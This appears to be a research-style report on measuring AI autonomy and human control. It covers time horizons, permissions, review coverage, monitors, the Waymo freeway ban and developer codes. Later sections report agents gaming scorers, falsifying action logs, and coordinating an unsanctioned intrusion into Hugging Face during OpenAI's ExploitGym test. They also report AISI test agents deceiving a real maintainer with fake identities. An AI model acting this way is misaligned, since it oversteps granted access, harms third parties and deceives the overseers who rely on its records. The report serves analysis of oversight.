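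Most of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. Much other work is harder to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's November update also included tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new tests for AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

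### Unaided work inside OpenAI

Companies can also measure how agents do on real assignments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. From March to October, the share that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

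Results varied greatly with the kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's breakdown with two more OpenAI figures from the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), one for technical questions and one for training and evaluation environments.

| Kind of work | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
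| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that, in broader categories, agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis and 43% of work on research infrastructure. The agents did best at monitoring training runs, which is a form of supervision, so some of the work OpenAI can most easily hand over is watching other AI systems.

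OpenAI acknowledges that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026). If researchers have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, the agents have improved less than the figures suggest, but if researchers now delegate harder work of the same length, the agents have improved more.

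Naam argues that data of this kind shows that METR's chart is a bad guide to real work. He estimates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. OpenAI's published figures roughly fit his estimate for the company. Treating its two ranges as three-hour and six-hour tasks and fitting METR's curve to the October results gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours and an 80% horizon of about 17 minutes. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the 80% figure lies far outside their range. Even so, a 50% horizon of about two hours is much shorter than the work week that METR's tasks suggest.

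Part of the gap comes from how each organisation counts human time. METR's experts start each task without background, as a new hire would, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own code. Naam writes that this could explain up to a tenfold difference. The rest is probably because OpenAI's tasks have vaguer goals and less orderly surroundings. OpenAI's figures are the better guide to how much of a company could run without its staff. METR's may be better for judging whether an agent could break into a computer network, because that task, like METR's own, has a clear test of success.

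Neither set of figures measures who decides what to work on. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents wrote. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. Infobae reports that one researcher credited Codex, the company's coding agent, with key insights for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

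### What its operators let it do

A company can put the same model in a sealed test environment or connect it to a power station. Stix and colleagues, whose damage scale appeared earlier, propose looking at three factors outside the model. They chose outside factors because researchers still understand too little about how a model's capabilities and tendencies contribute to loss of control. Stix and colleagues define the factors as follows:

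- **Deployment context** is what the system is for, together with the environment it works in. They suggest asking whether the setting is high-stakes, as critical infrastructure, the military and AI research are, and whether a failure could spread to connected systems.
- **Affordances** are the resources and opportunities a system has for affecting the world, such as a web browser or a bank login. They suggest asking whether the task needs each one, and what harm it would make possible.
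- **Permissions** are the authorisations to use those affordances. They recommend granting the minimum the task requires, a rule that computer security specialists call the principle of least privilege.

An agent with access to a mailbox has the affordance to send email, even if it has permission only to write drafts. This difference matters most when only an instruction enforces the permission. The coding agent that deleted a company's production database had been told to change nothing, but its access allowed it to delete everything. Anyone measuring an agent's freedom should therefore record both what it may do and what it could do if it ignored its instructions, because the difference shows how much the operator is relying on the agent to obey.

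There is no measure of permissions equivalent to the time horizon. Stix and colleagues offer questions instead. The answers go out of date because operators often grant a system more permissions as they get used to it. Stix and colleagues warn that future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more.

Operators can also narrow a system's freedom without making it less capable. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. In August it required staff to run its Astra model in more secure environments. OpenAI reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work it analysed then fell by 59% in a week, but growth in the use of other models offset about 85% of the drop. Restricting one model had moved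 much of the work to others, so permissions need to be assessed across all of a company's systems.

### How often a person checks

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, classify agents by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | How the work is divided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any point. |
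| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone and asks only when it is stuck or an action is risky. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does not ask. The user can watch and can press an emergency stop. |

Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design choice separate from its capability. A developer can build an agent on the most capable model available and have it ask for approval before every step.

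The scale has an ancestor in research on aircraft and control rooms. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, set out ten levels:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts.
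7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

At level 5 the computer waits for someone to approve its action, whereas at level 6 it goes ahead even if nobody is paying attention. Feng and colleagues' approver is close to level 5, and their observer falls somewhere from 7 to 9. Their collaborator and consultant have no obvious place on the older scale, which describes how people and machines share a single decision rather than a long task with many decisions. Parasuraman and colleagues also rated four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system that collects and analyses data automatically can still leave the choice of action to a person.

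Both scales describe the role that designers gave the user, which may differ from what the user does. A user who reads every request carefully before approving it is at the same level as one who clicks "yes" without looking. Measuring the difference would require counting how many important actions a person examined before they took effect, and little such data has been published.

The nearest figure is from OpenAI's September report. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge the sessions and left out those with unclear outcomes. Someone can check an agent's work without intervening if they find nothing to change. If interventions become rarer, that could mean the agents need less correction or that people have stopped checking.

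Infobae reports that in October, OpenAI's researchers ran the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. At peak times, two-thirds of them had at least four agents running at once. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day. Nobody can follow that much work step by step, but TechRadar reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

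### One model in two deployments

A company might use the same model for two jobs in its accounts department. One agent searches a copy of last year's ledger for errors at night and writes a report. Another prepares payments to suppliers during the day, and a clerk approves each one.

| | Overnight audit | Supplier payments |
|---|---|---|
| **50% time horizon** | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| **Deployment context** | A copy of the ledger, cut off from other systems | Live accounts and real suppliers |
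| **Affordances** | Reading the copy and writing to one folder | A bank login, the ledger and email |
| **Permissions** | Any action within the copy | Paying any invoice the clerk has approved |
| **User's role** | Observer | Approver |
| **Checking in practice** | An accountant tests 40 of the 400 reported errors before anyone acts on them | The clerk approves 400 invoices a day and opens eight of them |

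The audit is the more autonomous deployment when measured by the user's role, because the agent works all night without consulting anyone. But the company is taking a bigger risk with the payments. The accountant checks 10% of the results while mistakes are still harmless, and the clerk checks 2% just before the money leaves. The risk also depends on how the company enforces the clerk's approval. If the bank refuses any payment without it, the agent cannot act alone. If the rule exists only in the agent's instructions, the agent has the access it needs to pay anyone without approval.

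Adding the rows into one autonomy score would hide this. High scores are a good reason to want strong control, partly because an agent with a longer horizon might find more ways around a restriction, but they don't show whether the company has that control. Low scores don't prove control either, as the welfare office example showed. To find out whether it controls the payments agent, the company would have to stop the agent halfway through a batch, try to recover a payment, and see whether the clerks could get through the next day's invoices without the agent.

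## What people need in order to stay in control

A stop button alone would not give the company control of its payments agent, but it is harder to say what would. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that even people who discuss losing control at length often fail to say what control consists of.

Chin and colleagues define control as being able to choose realistic goals and then reliably reach them. The outcome must also depend on what people do. Nobody controls the sunrise, for example, because it would happen anyway. This definition covers whatever people can get done, not only command over a machine. People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court. But the four requirements that the researchers derive from the definition also apply to the narrower question of whether people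 can direct and stop an autonomous system.

### Four requirements

People in control can set goals and change them when circumstances change. Chin and colleagues describe a tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport. The tourist can take another road, book a later flight or, if the weather at the destination is dangerous, cancel the trip. Each change gives up a smaller goal to save a larger one. A tourist who refuses to leave the planned route may lose the whole holiday. Institutions can fail similarly when they cannot agree on a new goal, as in a deadlocked parliament, or when something else in effect chooses the goal for them. One of the paper's examples is a government that relies on AI recommendations when deciding whether to use force.

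Achieving a goal takes a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with the setting, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. The loop breaks if any part fails. Sensing failed on Air France Flight 447, when ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors and the crew lost control of an aircraft whose engines and wings were sound. Deciding fails when a drunk driver sees an obstacle but doesn't decide to avoid it, and intervening fails when a sober driver decides to brake but the brakes don't work. Deciding also requires a good enough model of the thing being controlled. An overseer who can read every line of an agent's log but can't tell what the agent will do next lacks such a model.

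The third requirement is what the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby called requisite variety, meaning a range of responses wide enough to match whatever the environment produces. A heating system with a perfect thermostat still fails in a blizzard if the boiler is too small, and it also fails if it measures the temperature only once a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice, and only what it will do counts toward this range. An off switch for a hospital's scheduling software therefore adds nothing to the hospital's range of responses if the hospital would never dare to use it. AI can also shrink that range, for example when a company dismisses the staff who could have done the work by hand.

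Finally, the goals of the parts have to serve the goals of the whole. Because a delivery company does not steer its trucks itself, it relies on drivers who want to finish their routes on time. Whether a driver also wants to learn the guitar is irrelevant, since alignment matters only where the driver's goals affect the company's. A mismatch there can be expensive, as when Air Canada's chatbot offered discounts that went against the airline's policy.

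The last two requirements conflict. An agent with wide discretion can handle more surprises but has more ways to work against its owner, and rules that prevent it from doing so also limit how it can react. The company in the payments example therefore has to choose how much flexibility to give up.

The list is better for diagnosis than for measurement. Chin and colleagues let each user define "reliably", and they acknowledge that the requirements overlap. For example, if an agent keeps pursuing a goal that no longer makes sense, that could count as a failure to reset the goal, a bad decision or a misalignment.

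### The safety engineer's version

Engineers who work on aircraft and power stations view control more procedurally. In the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), an accident happens when a system goes outside its safe limits, called safety constraints, because its controls did not keep it within them. A controller, which may be a person, a machine or an organisation, acts on a process and receives feedback about what the process is doing.

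System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the analysis that goes with the model, has four steps. The analyst lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draws the control structure, looks for control actions that would be unsafe, and works out what could cause each one. Barrett and colleagues adapted STPA to AI by asking how AI could cause failures in the controller, the process, the sensors and the actuators (the parts that carry out the controller's commands).

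For the payments agent, the loss is money sent to a fraudster, and the hazard is a payment going out on an invoice that nobody has examined. The safety constraint is that a person must examine every invoice before the bank pays it. The clerk is the controller, the bank's approval step is the actuator, and the list of invoices is the feedback. Suppose a false invoice arrives. The agent prepares the payment as instructed, the clerk approves it along with the rest of the 400 invoices the manager expects each day, and the bank pays it. The money is lost although nothing malfunctioned. The fault is in the structure, because the clerk has time to open only eight of the 400 invoices and approves the rest from the list alone.

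Barrett and colleagues consider this the main advantage over older methods, which look for broken components. It also shows why testing the agent alone would not reveal the problem. But their framework covers only a simple arrangement with one controller. It leaves out groups of agents, systems that modify their own training, and mixed teams of people and AI acting as controller. They also leave open whether it would work for AI far more capable than people. STPA starts from constraints that somebody has already chosen, so it covers the control loop in much more detail than it covers Chin and colleagues' first requirement, the ability to choose and change goals.

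### The time available

A sound control structure can still be too slow. People can prevent a harm only if

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm cannot be undone

Safety researchers at the University of York say an automated off switch must also detect bad behaviour reliably and act fast enough to prevent harm. They point out that some systems cannot stop immediately. A driverless car has to keep driving until it reaches a "minimum risk state", such as being stopped at the side of the road, so the time it takes to act includes that drive.

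The slowest stage can be an unexpected one. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not accurately classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. A better sensor would have helped little if the software still could not identify what it detected.

Operators can also give themselves more time to intervene. Suppose a company's bank can recall a transfer within 30 minutes of sending it, but the company takes 20 minutes to notice a bad transfer and its manager takes another 15 to respond. The company is five minutes too late. It could hire a quicker manager, or it could hold every payment for a day before releasing it. The delay is cruder, but it works even when the manager is briefly unavailable.

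### How much can people review?

Many plans for keeping control rely on people checking what agents do. In a hypothetical company, 1,000 agents each take 30 consequential actions an hour, such as making a payment or changing live software. If 20 reviewers each check 60 actions an hour, they check 4% of the total.

- Actions: 1,000 × 30 = 30,000 an hour
- Checks: 20 × 60 = 1,200 an hour
- Coverage: 1,200 ÷ 30,000 = 4%

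Checking every action would take 500 reviewers. The company could instead make the agents wait for approval, but each would then average 1.2 actions an hour instead of 30, or 4% as many. Even that rate is optimistic, because it assumes that a reviewer can understand an action in one minute. A House of Lords Library briefing on loss of control lists decisions that are too fast, complex or opaque to oversee, along with automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too much.

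If the reviewers choose their 4% at random, they have a 4% chance of seeing any single bad action. If a fault occurs n times, the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − 0.96ⁿ, which passes 50% at 17 occurrences and 95% at 74. Reviewers will probably know by the end of the day about a fault that turns up ten times an hour across the fleet. That delay is acceptable for misfiled documents, but not for a deleted database, because the first occurrence does the damage.

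An automated monitor can help reviewers find the harmful actions. Suppose 30 of every 30,000 hourly actions are harmful, and a monitor flags 90% of those and 3% of the harmless ones. It raises 926 alarms an hour, of which 27 are real, and the reviewers can check them all. If it flagged 5% of the harmless actions, it would raise more than 1,500 alarms an hour and the reviewers would fall behind. Even at 3%, about 33 of every 34 alarms are false, which can lead reviewers to stop reading them.

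The company also now depends on the monitor, which misses three harmful actions an hour. The reviewers have time to check only 274 of the 29,074 actions it does not flag each hour. At that rate they would find one missed harmful action about every 35 hours, and the monitor would have missed roughly 100 others in that time. If the monitor is an AI model with the same blind spots as the agents, it might miss far more than 10% of harmful actions, and the company would be slow to find out.

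Permission limits reduce the number of actions that need checking. If the company blocked nine in ten of the consequential actions, or made them reversible by having agents work on copies, 3,000 an hour would still need checking and coverage would rise to 40%. But someone has to decide correctly which actions are consequential, and some harms come from a series of steps that each look trivial.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions missed, out of 30 an hour | What the company now depends on |
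|---|---|---|
| **Random sampling** | About 29 | Faults that repeat and can be undone |
| **Monitor, with people checking its alarms** | About 3 | The monitor's accuracy, and reviewers who still read the alarms |
| **Permission limits, with random sampling of the rest** | About 2 | Correct limits, and software that enforces them |

Using the monitor and the permission limits together would leave about one missed action every five hours, assuming they fail independently. An agent trying to avoid detection would look for cases where both fail, so this estimate applies only to accidents. The permission limits may also prevent the agents from doing much of the work the company bought them for, which the table does not show.

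### Taking Waymo's cars off the freeway

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis within set areas and conditions. The taxis can request help from remote staff in ambiguous situations. They are highly autonomous by the measures in the previous section. In November 2026 they were an unusually clear case of people taking back some of a system's freedom.

Waymo paused freeway rides in May after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles in June, and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed section of US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic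 on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down, according to the description of the video in Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026).

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) changed Waymo's permit to bar its driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo stopped freeway rides the same day in all five markets where it offered them, although the DMV has no authority outside California (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Rides on city streets continued.

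Several people and organisations could restrict the cars, and some could act much faster than others. Some of their powers come from rules the California DMV announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

| Who | What they could take away | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A police officer at the scene** | One car's path, by driving in front of it | Seconds |
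| **Local emergency officials in California** | An area, for as long as an emergency lasts | Waymo must direct its cars to leave within two minutes of the order |
| **Waymo** | Freeway rides in every market | The same day as California's ban |
| **California DMV** | Freeways, or certain speeds, weather conditions and fleet sizes, within California | Five days after the incident on Interstate 280 |

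The rules also require companies to answer first responders within 30 seconds and to give them a way to override a car manually. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Chin and colleagues argue that control always depends on who has it and at what level. In this case, Waymo could not reliably keep its cars out of closed lanes. On 6 November it narrowed where they could drive, but three days later three more drove through coned-off lanes. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports 11 such entries since 1 October, which led to a second recall, of about 4,500 cars. Yet the company and the state could both take the cars off freeways altogether, and did, so people still had control at the level of the fleet.

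Whether the timing condition is met also depends on the level considered. A car in a closed lane could hit a worker within seconds, faster than any permit could be changed. The DMV's five days were soon enough only because, according to Waymo, the Route 101 incidents involved no collisions or injuries. The ban could only prevent further entries.

Some of this will not transfer to other autonomous systems. Waymo's cars are large and visible, and they are all run by one company that needs a permit. The state could also bar them from one kind of road without shutting down the service. Software agents may have none of these features, and governments may have no power over them equivalent to the DMV's. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists a "power to stop" among ten gaps in the country's approach to AI.

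### When keeping control has a price

Suspending freeway rides was costly for Waymo. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, said airport trips were a huge part of the value the company could gain, according to WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). He approved of the ban, which he called "more of a firm hand than we've seen before".

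In a September 2026 report quoted by NDTV, the Alan Turing Institute, a British research institute for AI, places a critical threshold at the point where keeping meaningful human authority "requires accepting slower decisions or lower measured task performance". Before that point, a company can keep people in charge without giving anything up, so doing so is weak evidence of what it would do under pressure. In the review example, requiring approval for every action would cut the agents to 4% of their speed. A company whose competitors did not require approval would have to decide whether control was worth being that much slower.

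The institute defines control as meaningful only if the people in charge have good grounds for judging the evidence, can question the options in front of them, and can impose a different one. California did well on enforcement, but it is less clear how well it can assess evidence. The DMV will lift the ban once Waymo shows that its corrections work, but the department told KQED for *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that the November incidents came after an earlier round of restrictions and corrections.

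Keeping control can also make people less safe. Waymo claims that its cars have 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers. That figure covers its driverless miles in general, not just those on freeways, but if it holds on freeways too, passengers who switch to human drivers because of the ban will be in more danger. A regulator can reasonably accept that for a few months to get a fault fixed, but it would be harder to justify for years. People will always have this reason not to interfere with an autonomous system that does its job better than they do.

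### Promises that models will accept correction

Some developers are trying to build models that accept human control. Anthropic trains its general-access Claude models using *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026). Under it, Claude should generally put safety first when aims conflict. By safety, Anthropic means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development. Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

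Microsoft tries to settle the Turing Institute's question in advance with its last rule, which puts control first even when that reduces performance. Both documents give outsiders a standard for judging the models, but neither is evidence that a model meets it. Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training, so the draft could not have shaped any model's behaviour. Anthropic does train on its constitution, but training can fail to produce the intended behaviour. Anthropic wants oversight because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. If training can leave a model with flawed values, it can also fail to make the model reliably accept correction, and people would most need it to accept correction when its values were flawed.

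The available techniques cannot yet close this gap. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, wrote in November that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The Turing Institute's report, as summarised in Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*, says that an AI "kill switch" is still a metaphor rather than proven engineering, and that scientists have yet to establish what evidence would show that one works.

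A written code therefore mainly addresses the fourth of Chin and colleagues' requirements, that the parts share the goals of the whole. California's ban did not depend on Waymo's cars sharing the state's goals, because the state had power over the company and the company could control its cars. A developer that relies on its model's good character for control has no other way to control it, so the code is most useful to developers who could still stop a model that didn't follow it.

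### Did people ever have control?

One objection is that people cannot lose control they never had. Chin and colleagues attribute this argument to Lee (2021) and also discuss a more general version by Watson and Brezovec (2025), in which politics and public debate behave more like turbulent ecologies than machines. On this view, outsiders can disturb them but never command them, and the belief that anyone is in control is a fantasy.

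Chin and colleagues agree that nobody has absolute control, since any goal may fail, any loop may break, and no range of responses covers every disturbance. But they don't think control has to be absolute. A shepherd with a dog can move a flock across a hill without directing each sheep, and clearly has more control than a shepherd whose flock has scattered. They add that Watson and Brezovec's advice, to observe how a system works and shape its conditions, comes close to what they mean by control, so part of the dispute is over the word's meaning.

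The reply succeeds, but it makes claims about lost control harder to establish. If control is a matter of degree, anyone who says that people have lost it needs to say what they controlled before and how much. People sometimes have more control over an autonomous system than over the humans who do the same job. California could ban Waymo's fleet from its freeways if a few of the cars drove into roadworks, but it could hardly ban all human drivers for the same reason.

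## Abrupt loss: systems that act against their operators

In an abrupt loss of control, a system works against its operators. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes, but there is no evidence that they were trying to defeat the people who had closed them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI traces the danger of abrupt loss to three conditions: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

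Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a program and scores the result with an automatic test. The company wants a program that works, but training has left the agent with a tendency to do whatever makes the test pass. Nobody notices the difference as long as honest repairs pass. If the test is faulty or the repair is impossible, only cheating will earn a good score, and the agent can cheat if it has the skill to tamper with the test and its environment leaves the test within reach. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the agent gets a good score, which training rewards, without doing the work.

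A developer can prevent the failure by removing any one of the conditions, either by training the agent differently, using a less capable one, or putting the test out of reach. But the conditions are not independent, because a more capable agent may also get around barriers and hide its goal.

### Why skill can make the failure worse

Although skill usually makes a system safer, it also helps a system with the wrong goal reach that goal. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that greater capability can help misaligned systems discover loopholes and conceal their actions. An unchanged barrier that stopped last year's agents may therefore fail against this year's. Concealment also interferes with training, because undetected cheating gets the same reward as honest work, and training strengthens whatever behavior is rewarded.

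OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that most of the cheating OpenAI sees is simple, such as finding an answer on a public website, but that it has become more complex as models have improved. For example, one agent in training was asked to recreate a software package. It exploited a previously unknown weakness in the testing system to get the original, submitted a copy and received a high reward.

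Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model in one analysis of its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as capability increased. AISI thinks the details of training matter more. But a more capable model could still cheat successfully more often, because more of its attempts may work. If one model tries to cheat in 10% of runs and succeeds once in 100 attempts, it cheats successfully in 0.1% of runs. A more skilled model that tries in only 5% of runs but succeeds once in five attempts cheats successfully in 1% of runs, ten times as often. The more skilled model may also do more damage each time.

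### How a test became an attack on another company

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent is given a program with a known vulnerability and must use only that vulnerability to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended the agents to work without access to one another or the internet. It had also left out some of the safeguards its public models have, to see the full extent of the agents' abilities.

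Some of the tasks had no solution. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events for METR from about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, starting on 7 July. About 95% of the agents that took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on the public model GPT-5.6 Sol.

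On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages in an internal service that the agents used to install software, and it posted a request for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face.

The agents divided up the work. One with a large computing budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and others subdivided them. Some recruited agents that were near the end of their budgets to run experiments that could ruin the recruits' scores but would give the rest useful information. The agents also set up mailboxes and a system of holds and vetoes. They later added digital signatures, after one agent accidentally impersonated another. The system often worked badly. One agent announced a risky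 plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived.

On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents combined stolen access with previously unknown security weaknesses to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They spread through its systems and obtained some private data. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack took part in it.

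### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the ExploitGym scorer worked. Early reports, such as Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), said the agents wanted to steal the answers to the test, but they had figured out how to produce the flags within hours of setting up the message board. They had also read the research paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they spent days looking for ways to fool this check.

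OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. An agent could have received full marks by submitting the flag it already had, so the attack could not have improved its score.

Agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. At least 20% showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained commands or results that differed from what had happened. All the falsifications Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and the agents' reasoning was about deceiving the automatic scorer rather than people. That distinction is not very reassuring, because a person investigating the agents would have read the same falsified records.

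OpenAI reports that some agents refused to take part, and one called the break-in clearly unethical. Their refusals did not stop the attack. Others hesitated but went ahead. One had written that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated this as authorisation and continued.

The evidence about the models' motives comes from the reasoning they wrote as they worked, which may leave out the real causes of their behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI agents to read it. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. Their finding that the attacking agents had the flags well before they attacked Hugging Face is more secure, because it rests on a sequence of events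 and OpenAI reports it too.

### Who noticed, and how it stopped

The attack lasted days, but the behaviour behind it began two months earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| **12 May** | During training, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file. |
| **Late May** | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
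| **4–5 July** | Heavy agent activity causes an outage, and OpenAI opens a security investigation. Repairs erase the message board. |
| **7–8 July** | OpenAI restarts its tests, and agents set up a new board. |
| **10–12 July** | Agents find the credentials and spread through Hugging Face's systems. |
| **13 July** | Hugging Face shuts the agents out. |
| **16 July** | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion publicly. |
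| **19 July** | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate. Agents gain administrator access to one of its research clusters, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests. |
| **20–21 July** | OpenAI connects the activity to Hugging Face and discloses its role. |

Much of the attack ended before Hugging Face acted. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators think an outside process ended their runs, but don't know which one or why. Hugging Face removed the remaining agents the next day. Some of them mistook the loss of access for a technical fault and waited for it to end.

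OpenAI was much slower. Agents spent the next six days working their way into OpenAI's internal systems. The alert on 19 July came eight days after they first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI began to stop the tests that same day, so by the timing condition in the previous section, detection was the stage that failed.

OpenAI had software that monitors its models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That claim may overstate how well the monitor would have worked, because OpenAI improved its monitoring methods during the investigation, when it already knew what to look for.

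The full extent of the activity is less certain. The OECD incident monitor entry *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) describes agents posting more than 18,000 messages on a German programming site, but it is weak evidence because an AI system wrote the summary. Wijk and colleagues did not examine events after 13 July, or whether agents had used the message board to attack other targets.

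### Agents that deceived real people in a British test

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI discovered that agents in one of its own tests had been acting against real people. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes running seven models on simulated computer networks, where an agent might have to find a protected piece of data. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

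| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic)** | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI)** | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| **Five other models** | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent using Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, and when someone challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. As at OpenAI, agents in separate runs also began to work together without anyone setting this up. One agent left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

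AISI had given the agents internet access but had not prohibited deception or told them what they could not do online. Their actions therefore went against the testers' intentions but broke no explicit rule. The agents in ExploitGym, by contrast, were told which method to use and spent days trying to get around those instructions.

The unsanctioned activity took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on the morning of the 28th, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. Containment began three days after the first unsanctioned action because nobody had built a monitor to watch the test as it ran.

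The test conditions make it hard to estimate how common such behaviour would be elsewhere. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, which ordinary users cannot do. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going outside the intended task, but agents behaved similarly in some runs with correct instructions. AISI was not yet certain whether the agents had recognised that their targets were real. If they thought the whole exercise was fictional, the test is weaker evidence that they would knowingly attack real people.

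### How cheating spreads between agents

The agents in the Hugging Face attack influenced one another, but an investigation after the fact cannot show how much. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured this kind of influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. An agent that followed these instructions would fail the faulty test or report it.

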